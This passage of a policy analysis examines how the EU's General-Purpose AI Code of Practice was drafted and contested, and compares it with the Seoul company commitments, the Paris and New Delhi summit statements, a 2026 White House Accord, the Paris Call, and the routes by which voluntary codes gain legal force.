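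The AI Office chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to write the drafts, based on their expertise and on their having no financial interest in the outcome. They led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risk, technical ways to reduce it, and companies' internal governance. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the third group, and Alexander Peukert, a German law professor, co-chaired the first.

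Unlike the experts at UNESCO, the EU's experts controlled the drafting until the end. They briefed the member states and the European Parliament, but no delegation could put brackets around a sentence or block the text by breaking silence. The companies had a different kind of leverage, because the code would have been of little use if none of the large developers signed it.

Most participants had few ways to influence the experts. An organisation could send one representative to each working group, and each group had about 300 people, according to MediaLaws. Members could answer online polls, submit questions, fill in a questionnaire or apply to speak, but the organisers selected only ten speakers for each meeting. Participants also had two weeks to comment in writing, according to the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers had these options too,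 and could also attend separate workshops with the chairs. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared.

| Text | Published | Comments due | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 22 measures, with open questions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 21 commitments, with sample performance indicators |
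| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 18 commitments, no performance indicators |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | 12 commitments in three chapters |

The chairs printed open questions under the measures they had not settled, rather than using brackets. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), for example, they asked what would count as an appropriate outside evaluator while the industry was still immature. The draft drew 354 written submissions, and the chairs published the second draft three weeks after comments closed. They admitted they had not had time to consider everything.

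The chairs also explained some of their changes, which neither the G7 nor the UN negotiators did in their published drafts. For example, the first draft would have required the safety report that providers send to the AI Office to match the document a company used internally when deciding whether to release a model. The chairs dropped this requirement in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), explaining that some respondents had warned that company lawyers might start to demand strict approval before staff could research risks. The chairs did not name the respondents, but readers can still judge the argument.

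The chairs had planned to publish the third draft in the week of 17 February 2025 but published it on 11 March. According to MediaLaws, drafting then paused after criticism of that draft while the drafters consulted providers. The final text came out ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May and 23 days before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply.

### Three measures across the four texts

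Three disputed measures show how the text changed between the first draft and the final code.

| Text | Risks that every signer must assess | Outside evaluation before release | Data sets bought from third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Six, including large-scale discrimination | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract |
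| Second draft | Five, still including discrimination, plus a second list to consider | A separate commitment, with assessors' reports included in the safety report | Due diligence kept |
| Third draft | Four, with discrimination moved to the second list | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Final code | The same four, plus a process for identifying others | Required unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe | No separate measure |

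#### The list of systemic risks

The six risks in the first draft were cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over autonomous models, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, the chairs merged automated research into loss of control and added a separate list of risks that providers only had to consider, such as privacy violations and major accidents. In the third draft, they moved discrimination to that list.

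Google and Microsoft had both asked for that change. Corporate Europe Observatory saw confidential papers that the two companies had sent to member states, and reports that they made the request in identical wording. The shared wording is good evidence of coordinated lobbying, and the papers show that the companies were also trying to influence the text through governments. They are weaker evidence that the lobbying persuaded the chairs, because the Act gave them another possible reason for the change. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, so discrimination may not qualify, since much simpler systems can also discriminate.

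The chairs' critics rejected this narrow reading. The digital rights organisation CDT argues in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that advanced models make existing harms worse because companies will build so many applications on them. It also points out that the Act's recitals mention bias and discrimination. Civil society groups protested in an open letter, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, to express their "great concern".

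They regained some of what they had lost when the final text required providers to analyse whether other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, are systemic in their case. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, welcome the end of the two-tier list. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part in all four working groups, credits participants' feedback for the wider range of risks. But the code still names four risks that every signer must assess, and discrimination is not one of them. Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to add it in a future revision.

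Putting the list in a code also raised a legal problem. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office observed that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that did not sign. It suggested that parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines instead.

#### Outside evaluation

The final code kept the requirement that providers get an independent evaluation of new models with systemic risk, but it exempts models that are "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Torchio and Goodger expect companies to use the exemption rarely, because companies want each release to look different from the last. Soder and Prović say more cautiously that the duty applies only under specific circumstances. How widely it applies will depend largely on how the AI Office treats developers' frequent small updates to existing models.

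Opposition to the measure began early. In a 2024 article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the lawyers Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess cited third-party audits as an example of a requirement that went beyond the code's proper task. An unnamed employee of a non-profit later told Corporate Europe Observatory that technology companies had resisted external evaluation, though less strongly than they had resisted the copyright measures. No public document connects the exemption to a particular company's request.

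The first two drafts required companies to set up reporting channels for whistleblowers and protect staff who used them. The final code omits these requirements and only refers to the existing EU directive on whistleblowers. Soder and Prović say the directive would probably not cover employees in the United States, where several of the largest developers are based. The published texts do not show who asked for the requirements to be removed.

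#### Copyright

In a paper seen by Corporate Europe Observatory, employers called copyright the "make or break" chapter of the code. Google and Microsoft objected in particular to checking the copyright status of data sets they bought from others. They argued that this would reverse the normal burden of proof by making them prove their compliance. The third draft weakened the measure, and the final code omits it. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) counts five copyright measures in the final text. Torchio and Goodger complain that the main restrictions apply only to data companies collect by web crawling, the automated copying of web pages.

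This is the best documented of the three disputes, because the companies' objections and the successive retreats are on record. But some parts of the copyright chapter became stronger. In the first draft, the chairs only encouraged providers to name a contact for authors and artists and to accept their complaints. From the second draft onwards, larger providers had to do both. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the third draft had replaced a ban on infringing uses of a model with a duty to make reasonable efforts. Under the final code, providers must reduce the risk of infringing output and prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service.

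Providers' copyright commitment to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can tell crawlers to stay away, hardly changed across the first draft, the second draft and the final code. The protocol was already an established convention, so promising to obey it was probably less of a burden for companies than promising to investigate every data set they bought.

These disputes fit the prediction that bargaining becomes harder when a voluntary text will have legal effects. The chairs barely changed the general aims in the preamble between drafts, while participants fought over measures that the AI Office could later check. In August 2024, before the plenary first met, Padova and Thess published a study with ten recommendations on the drafting, so lawyers were involved early too. The chairs took almost eight months from first draft to final text, compared with less than six for the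 Global Digital Compact. But they also had to write far more technical detail, which may explain the difference just as well.

### Assessment by the Commission and the AI Board

Article 56 required the AI Office and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, to assess whether the code covered providers' duties under the Act. The Commission issued a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, the day before those duties took effect, and the Board also found the code adequate.

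According to MediaLaws, the Commission found that the standard form in the transparency chapter would give regulators consistent information, that the copyright chapter would help providers adopt the policy the Act requires, and that the safety chapter gave adequate guidance on systemic risk. Following the copyright chapter does not prove that a company has obeyed copyright law, which is for the courts to decide. The Act also calls for performance indicators "as appropriate". The chairs had removed them in the third draft, and the Commission accepted this for the time being but encouraged companies to develop some later.

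The Commission had helped produce the code it was assessing. Its AI Office had appointed the chairs, given them legal advice and organised the meetings. The AI Board was more independent, but the chairs had briefed its members since November 2024, and by August a negative assessment would have left companies without a code on the day their duties began. MediaLaws criticises the Commission's opinion for largely avoiding the complaints about procedure. The Commission can also give the code general validity throughout the EU, which is one of the ways voluntary texts gain legal force.

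### Who signed and who refused

The day after the code's publication, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all declined to commit, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* (2025). Three weeks later, 26 companies had signed, as reported in Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral.

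A later list, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), has 21 full signatories. It omits eight small firms from the first group and adds three companies, including the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The Commission does not explain the omissions. The total is not a good measure of the code's reach, because only a few companies in the world develop models with systemic risk. Farrell and Emborg put the number at 11 in August 2025.

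Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The company said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions were an overreach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had already called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its chief lobbyist had warned that the company would not sign without significant changes. No company based in China had signed by August 2025 either.

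Google had also cast doubt on its participation before the text was final, but it then signed. The late changes may have satisfied it, or it may have been bluffing to obtain them. The chairs could not tell which was true during the drafting. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission did not want to give the companies everything but had to give them enough to make them sign.

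### Privileged access

The main complaint about the procedure was that providers had better access than everyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory found that nearly half of the organisations invited to the provider workshops were American companies. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. In the working groups, they mostly submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the chairs should answer, and they could not unmute themselves or use a chat. They sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the draft.

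Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that "No one received any 'structural favouring'" and that everyone had used the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of the procedure, in which providers attend dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

The Act gave the Commission a better defence. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite providers to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and other groups "may support the process". Padova and Thess used this distinction to argue that providers had too little influence, since they understood the technology best but made up about 4 per cent of the participants. Google made a similar complaint to the Commission in January 2025. But the providers' share of participants is a poor measure of their influence.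 CSIS predicted after the first draft that the most important exchanges would be in the provider workshops, because only the providers would have to carry out the measures.

Separate meetings with providers make sense when experts need to know whether a test is feasible. But other participants can check what the companies tell the experts only if they receive a record. In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the European Commission promised to share minutes of the workshops with all plenary participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received the minutes.

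With the third draft, the chairs announced extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build products on others' models. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, objected that the civil society workshop came only when the organisers were saying that only minor changes were possible. Access narrowed further after that. Ten days before the final text was published, Nemitz and Oueslati complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission was giving privileged access to a few leading American companies. Torchio and Goodger, who otherwise praise how the Commission managed the drafting, heard from experts in the working groups that the process became much less transparent around the time of the third draft.

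A separate complaint concerned the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS organised meetings and, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, reviewed or summarised written comments. All three had business or membership ties to large technology companies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were not illegal and did not automatically create a conflict of interest, but could still be a political problem. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025. Padova and Thess, writing from the providers' side, had also warned against letting consultants screen participants' comments.

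### Dilution and overreach

Corporate Europe Observatory summed up the changes between the second and third drafts as obligations turning into encouragements. The chairs described the same revision as clarification and simplification. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) says the copyright section keeps the core measures "in a simplified and clearer form". That fairly describes the shorter structure, but not the change from due diligence to reasonable efforts to obtain information, which requires less of providers.

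The critics' comparison also has a weakness. They measured each version against the second draft, which the chairs had published as a work in progress and warned might change. A demanding clause in an early draft may show only what some participants wanted, not that they could have got it. The final code is still far more specific than the G7 code or the promises that companies made at the Seoul summit. Soder and Prović point to its templates, timelines and instructions on what to test and when.

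Companies made the opposite complaint, that the experts were using the code to add duties that legislators had not enacted. The United States government supported the companies. In April 2025 its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter criticising the code, and after the code was approved, the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

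The chairs answered the charge of overreach by writing in the drafts that the Act's provisions had been their main guide. In the second draft, they also named the article behind each group of commitments. Virkkunen promised in February 2025 that the code would not create "any extra burden". The Commission answers the charge of coercion by saying that a company can comply with the Act without signing the code. That is legally correct, as Meta's refusal shows, but companies that decline may face more questions from the regulator, which puts some pressure on them to sign.

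The two sides disagreed partly because the Act is so general. It requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks without specifying an outside evaluator or a list of tests. Any detailed measure therefore goes beyond the Act's wording, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it explains the duty or extends it. The chairs still had to include detail, because companies could not have learned how to comply from a vague code.

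### The 2026 code on AI-generated content

The AI Office again used independent experts for its second code under the Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The code helps companies comply with Article 50, which requires providers of generative systems to mark their output so that software can detect it, and organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial.

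The Office worked on a smaller scale this time, with six experts and over 180 stakeholders, or about 30 stakeholders per expert, compared with about 75 for the earlier code. The subject was also narrower, so the experts did not have to define systemic risk or settle what companies owe the people whose work is in their training data.

The Article 50 talks had one group for providers and another for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, such as broadcasters and advertisers. In the earlier talks, publishers and other media companies had mainly been outsiders trying to restrain the providers. Article 50 gives some of these companies duties of their own, so they were also negotiating over what they might have to do.

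Torchio and Goodger had called the new code a chance for the Commission to improve its procedure. They noted that no EU legislation regulates how to draft a code of practice, and recommended official rules to make the work more transparent and represent different interests more fairly. A smaller forum makes it easier for participants to be heard in meetings, but it does less to reduce unequal access, which also depends on whom the experts meet separately and whether the other participants can read the minutes.

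## Taking the text to ministers and leaders

The companies that took part in drafting the EU code could read the final text before their executives decided whether to sign. Most other codes reach ministers, heads of government or chief executives at a summit or a White House meeting, on a date set in advance. Approval may take only a signature or a name on a list. Leaders can still change or abandon what officials have prepared, or refuse a finished text on the day.

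This step varied considerably across five texts from 2024 to 2026: the company commitments from the Seoul summit, the statements of the Paris and New Delhi summits, the White House Accord and the Paris Call.

### What approval adds and what it can undo

A summit gives the drafters a deadline. Officials who have not settled a clause by then must drop it, make it vaguer or leave their leaders with nothing to announce. The three summits after Bletchley came at intervals of six months, nine months and a year, so each host had roughly that long to write a new text.

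Approval also ties well-known people to a promise. Few people outside the negotiations know which civil servant accepted a draft, but journalists can question a president or chief executive about a signature for years. When a text has no penalties, a signer who ignores it mainly risks embarrassment.

Leaders can also overturn their officials' plans. In the summer of 2026, senior American officials favoured a self-regulatory body for AI, modelled on the one that polices American brokerage firms. It would have tested advanced models for security risks before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the idea, and officials had presented it to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In mid-August Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told President Trump directly that he opposed it, according to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic summary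 of Politico's reporting. The administration was also considering a looser arrangement proposed by the investor David Sacks and modelled on the film industry's trade association.

The White House Accord, which Trump signed about six weeks after that conversation, contains no such body. This does not prove that Zuckerberg's objection ended the officials' plan, since a White House spokesperson told Politico that every option was still under discussion. But Politico described direct talks between Trump and technology executives as an informal and decisive part of policymaking that sometimes stops or changes an initiative at the last moment.

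Refusing to approve a code carries no legal penalty, and neither does declining to join a treaty. Unlike a treaty, a code lets a government that stays out follow as much of it as it likes, or sign later without asking its parliament. A company that declined the EU code still had to satisfy a regulator, but no statute backed any of these five texts, so those who stayed out risked mainly criticism and less influence over the next version.

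### Who approves, and in how many texts

The organisers of a code must decide whether to require consensus. Under consensus, as in the G7, every member can insist on changes. With open signature, the host circulates a text and lists whoever accepts it. Objectors can decline to sign, but they cannot block the text.

Open signature should let a host keep a clause that a few participants dislike, but if the host badly wants one of them to sign, such as the United States, it has to treat that government almost as if it had a veto. The host can also leave the list of signatories open after the ceremony and hope that reluctant governments join later.

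States that had no part in the drafting may also be reluctant to sign. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) raises this concern about the Council of Europe's AI convention, which might produce firmer commitments but put off governments that see it as the work of a closed group. A code should meet less reluctance because signing it creates no legal duty, but states that join late usually have to accept the existing wording.

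The organisers must also decide whether to include companies. Governments can promise to fund research or change the law, but a promise to test an unreleased model or hold it back has to come from the company developing it. If companies and governments sign one text, readers can see what each group has promised the other, but both groups must be able to accept all of it. Separate texts let each group negotiate only its own promises, but the promises in one text may not respond to those in the other.

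### Separate texts in Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024. Governments there issued declarations, and sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were separate from the summit's more general business pledge.

Each of these companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, explaining how it would assess severe risks and the thresholds at which it would consider them intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The signers included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China.

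A promise not to release a product is unusually demanding for a voluntary text. The sixteen competing companies could accept it partly because each would decide for itself how much risk was too much, so they only had to agree on what a framework should contain and when it was due. The deadline gave outsiders something definite to check.

The companies kept similar discretion over outside scrutiny. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others were involved in assessing risks, so a company could meet that commitment by saying that it involved no outsiders.

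### Two refusals in Paris

In February 2025, France presented a statement for governments and international organisations at a summit it co-hosted with India. The statement's priorities included making AI open, inclusive, ethical, trustworthy and sustainable. In *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, the columnist Olson wrote that the statement was 799 words long and complained that it dealt more with economic opportunity than with the safety measures of earlier summits.

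The number of signers is uncertain. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gives the number as 58 countries, while Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* gives it as 61. The list reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* includes Estonia twice. These differences hardly matter for a text without legal force, but a treaty's depositary, the office that keeps the official record, has to know exactly who has joined.

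The United States gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The nearest thing to an explanation is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off, and he rejected what he saw as ideological interference in AI systems. But Olson pointed out that the statement regulated nothing. She suspected that American worries about China were the real cause, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and very capable model a few weeks earlier.

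The wording may also have mattered. The title included the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", and the Trump administration had just begun to remove diversity and climate aims from federal policy. The new government wanted to show a break with its predecessor, and refusing a mild text was an easy way to do it.

Britain complained that the statement was too weak. A government spokesperson said that it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance", and the government also felt that it did not deal adequately with national security. On the summit's last day, the prime minister's spokesperson had told reporters that discussions were continuing. It is unclear from this remark whether British officials were seeking amendments or only deciding whether to sign. Britain also had a diplomatic reason to hesitate, since signing would have separated it from Washington.

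If the stated reasons were sincere, adding detail on global governance might have brought Britain in but would have made the text harder for the United States to accept. The French hosts kept the signers they had. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called ambiguous pledges of this kind a step backwards. He wanted the summit to turn the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into requirements to test systems before release and share the results.

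### Wider agreement in New Delhi

A year later, more than 80 states and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration. The Indian hosts built the text around access to AI, skills, economic growth and trustworthy systems. Its practical initiatives, such as a shared collection of technical tools and benchmarks, are voluntary.

The same American administration refused one general text and endorsed another, so vagueness alone does not explain either decision. An emphasis on spreading the technology fit Vance's speech better than an emphasis on governing it. The administration had also had a year to settle its policy, and India, as host, had a different relationship with Washington. The two lists of signatories do not show which of these differences mattered.

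### A chief executive's draft at the White House

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea for the White House Accord to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for the Chinese president. The two men sat next to each other and discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about principles the companies could present at their next meeting with Trump.

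Drawing on reporting by Semafor and Politico, Stan (2026) writes in *Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg wrote a draft and sent it to other executives before the meeting, while Huang gathered support. Trump and the six companies approved the text on 29 September, about a week after the dinner. The head of a signatory company therefore drafted the text, while the White House provided the occasion and the president's signature.

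It is less certain whether officials negotiated the text. Two of the five people who spoke to Politico said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape it before the lunch. This is evidence that officials commented on the text, but not that government departments or delegations submitted rounds of amendments, as they usually do. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, wrote that the participants forged the agreement at the lunch itself. Almost two dozen executives met for nearly two hours, so they may have made some changes, but since a draft was already in circulation, they more probably used the time to approve it. All of these accounts of the drafting rely on anonymous sources, and Meta declined to comment.

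The companies could agree quickly because the text is one page long and leaves the hardest choices to each of them. Eastland noted that the text says companies "should" implement the four layers of control, from internal checks to a board committee. That wording reads as advice to the whole industry, but the text ends with what reads as a promise by the signers, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

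That wider audience has not promised anything. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) observed that the text covers companies that deploy advanced models as well as the few that train them. It was unclear whether the deployers, a much larger group, would adopt it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended the lunch without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

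The Accord probably required a bigger change from the administration than from some of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to using independent evaluators, and Illinois had passed a law requiring safety audits. But Trump officials had distrusted the groups best placed to evaluate models, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often want to slow AI development. Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". After the president signed a text recommending such assessments, officials who worked with evaluators could cite his approval.

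He also had an electoral reason to sign something. More than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI safeguards, according to a poll that Eastland cited five weeks before the midterm elections.

### The missing auditor standard and the reply that it is a start

Critics quickly pointed out that there were no penalties and no auditing standard. The signers had also not agreed on a common auditor or a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *Tech companies to police AI amid calls for global regulations*. NDTV Profit reported that Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks of AI.

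An audit verdict means little without a standard, because a strict auditor could fail controls that a lenient one would pass, and a company could choose the lenient auditor. The signers also described the arrangement differently. Elon Musk of xAI compared it to "grading each other's homework" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), which suggests review by competitors, whereas the text calls for an independent outsider.

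Zuckerberg answered that the Accord was "a start" and that nobody meant it to be the only thing the companies would do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called it a start and told reporters that how to address the risks was still under discussion. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Sacks treated the matter as largely settled and credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility. People who approve a short text together can thus expect quite different things to follow from it.

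The signers went further on 3 December, when they met administration officials and agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. This partly answers the complaint that the Accord had no timetable. But the standards are for a company's own controls, so an auditor could start work on time without a common method for judging those controls.

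The text is not binding, but the plan to keep meeting may still cause legal trouble, and a signature can become evidence in a lawsuit about something else. The companies agreed to set standards together, and Crowell & Moring warned that this might raise concerns under antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to slow the pace of AI development.

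### One text for governments and companies in the Paris Call

According to ABC Color, the Paris Call of 9 November followed talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, almost five months earlier. About fifty people took part in the November meeting, some by video link.

The lists of participants and signers do not match. The French presidency counted executives from seven companies at the meeting, but ten companies signed, so at least three probably approved the text without taking part. The British and Japanese prime ministers, Sierra Leone's leader and the American treasury secretary took part but are not among the signers listed in Sabah. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* nevertheless counts Japan as an early endorser, perhaps because its prime minister was at the meeting.

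Neither Britain nor Japan publicly opposed the text. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute and wanted to raise the subject at the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. These remarks are consistent with wanting to keep other options open, but neither leader gave them as a reason for not signing.

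In the text, the signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They planned a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agreed to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents and to study a new mechanism for international cooperation. Governments planned to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers.

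Because one text covered both groups, developers could trade their promises of openness for the governments' promise on liability. The governments aimed to protect victims and give companies legal certainty. Companies had a reason to want that certainty, since unclear rules make it hard to estimate the cost of an accident. The finished text is consistent with such a trade, but no published draft shows that the two sides bargained over it.

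The French presidency presented the Call as the first text to unite company commitments in support of a coordinated international response. The Seoul commitments had already brought together companies from several continents, so the Call was new mostly because governments signed the same text as companies.

The Call met much the same criticism as the Accord. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Of the six companies in the Accord, which included Google and Meta, only Anthropic and OpenAI also joined the Call. Microsoft signed the Call after staying out of the Accord.

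### Breadth of signature and precision of content

The table compares the number of initial signers with how exactly they described what they would do.

| Text | Initial signers | Most specific commitment | Deadline in the text | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | Publish risk thresholds and hold back models that exceed them | The next summit, in France | Explain what role outsiders have, if any |
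| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | General aims, such as trustworthy and sustainable AI | None | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 states and organisations, including the US and China | General aims and voluntary joint projects | None | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies and President Trump | Set up four layers of control | None, though the signers set dates in December | Independent auditor, with no stated standard |
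| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six states, ten companies and four civil society bodies | Publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format | None | Evaluation by qualified independent experts |

The two texts with the most signers are the least precise, as one would expect if each additional government could raise another objection. But they are also the only two that no company signed. A company can say exactly what it will do with its own model, while a government would first have to persuade or compel a developer to act. The type of signer may therefore explain the lack of precision as well as the number of signers does.

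Among the texts that companies signed, those with more signatories are not less precise. Sixteen companies in Seoul accepted a deadline and a condition for holding back a model, while six companies at the White House accepted neither. The Seoul text could be both broadly supported and precise because it let each company choose its own thresholds, but outsiders may then find it hard to compare one company's promise with another's.

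The number of signatures is also a poor guide to how much of the industry a text covers. The Accord has only six company signatories, but they include most of the leading American developers. About sixty governments signed in Paris, but the United States, which has authority over those developers, did not. A host that wants to influence the most advanced models may gain more by persuading one reluctant government or company with control over them than by adding many willing signers.

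The five cases show that a vague text can still fail to win a signature, as in Paris, and that competitors from several countries can sign a fairly exact one, as in Seoul. They cannot show how often either happens, or what would have happened with different wording. They also leave out texts that leaders abandoned before anyone announced them. If precise drafts fail more often than vague ones, comparing adopted texts will make precision look easier to obtain than it is.

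### The call for a global framework

On 21 September 2026, between the Évian talks and the Paris Call, 22 political leaders issued a firmer statement calling for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched the statement, which also urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

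The leaders of Canada, Finland and Norway endorsed both this statement and the Paris Call. In September, when no companies were signing, they wanted testing to be mandatory. Seven weeks later they signed a voluntary text alongside some of the companies that such a rule would cover. These positions are compatible, since a government can accept a promise while it seeks a law. But it is easier for governments to demand a duty of companies outside the negotiation than to get those companies to sign up to it.

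UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the September statement. On 23 November he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He proposed a deadline and a general aim, but only the member states can give negotiators a mandate.

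A year would be short for negotiating a framework with independent oversight. The Global Digital Compact took 18 months, and independent oversight would probably be at least as contentious as the new institutions in the Compact. If the members insist on consensus, the United States, which has already rejected centralised control of AI at the UN, could delay or weaken the framework. The members could finish sooner by opening a text for signature, but the framework might then begin without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

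## How a voluntary text gains legal force later

A code that leaders approve as voluntary can gain legal effect years later, even if its text never changes. Signing it remains non-binding, but a separate legal act can give it force. A statute may require a regulator to judge companies by the code, a public buyer may write it into a contract, or a prosecutor may sue a company for falsely claiming to follow it. Legislators can also copy its contents into a law, which then binds companies that never signed.

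Most soft rules on AI have not gained legal force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the study were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Definitions of general-purpose AI appeared mostly in guidance and strategy documents, so a legislator who needs one will often find it in a voluntary text.

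### The disinformation code and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation is the best documented case of a voluntary code given a legal role by statute. Online platforms, advertisers and other groups agreed it in 2018. They strengthened it in 2022 with the stated aim of having it recognised under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to the Transparency Centre's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*. The large platforms therefore knew well in advance that regulators might use the text to judge them.

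Article 35 of the Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to reduce the systemic risks that their services create. On 13 February 2025 the European Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the disinformation code as a code of conduct under the Act, with effect from 1 July. The duty to reduce risks was already binding, and the Commission described the code as a benchmark for deciding whether a platform meets it.

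The largest platforms that sign must now also have an independent auditor check every year whether they have kept the commitments they accepted, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. The 43 commitments cover subjects such as political advertising, manipulation of services and access for researchers. Any signer may still withdraw, and the code includes fact-checking but does not require it, as Digital Journal reported.

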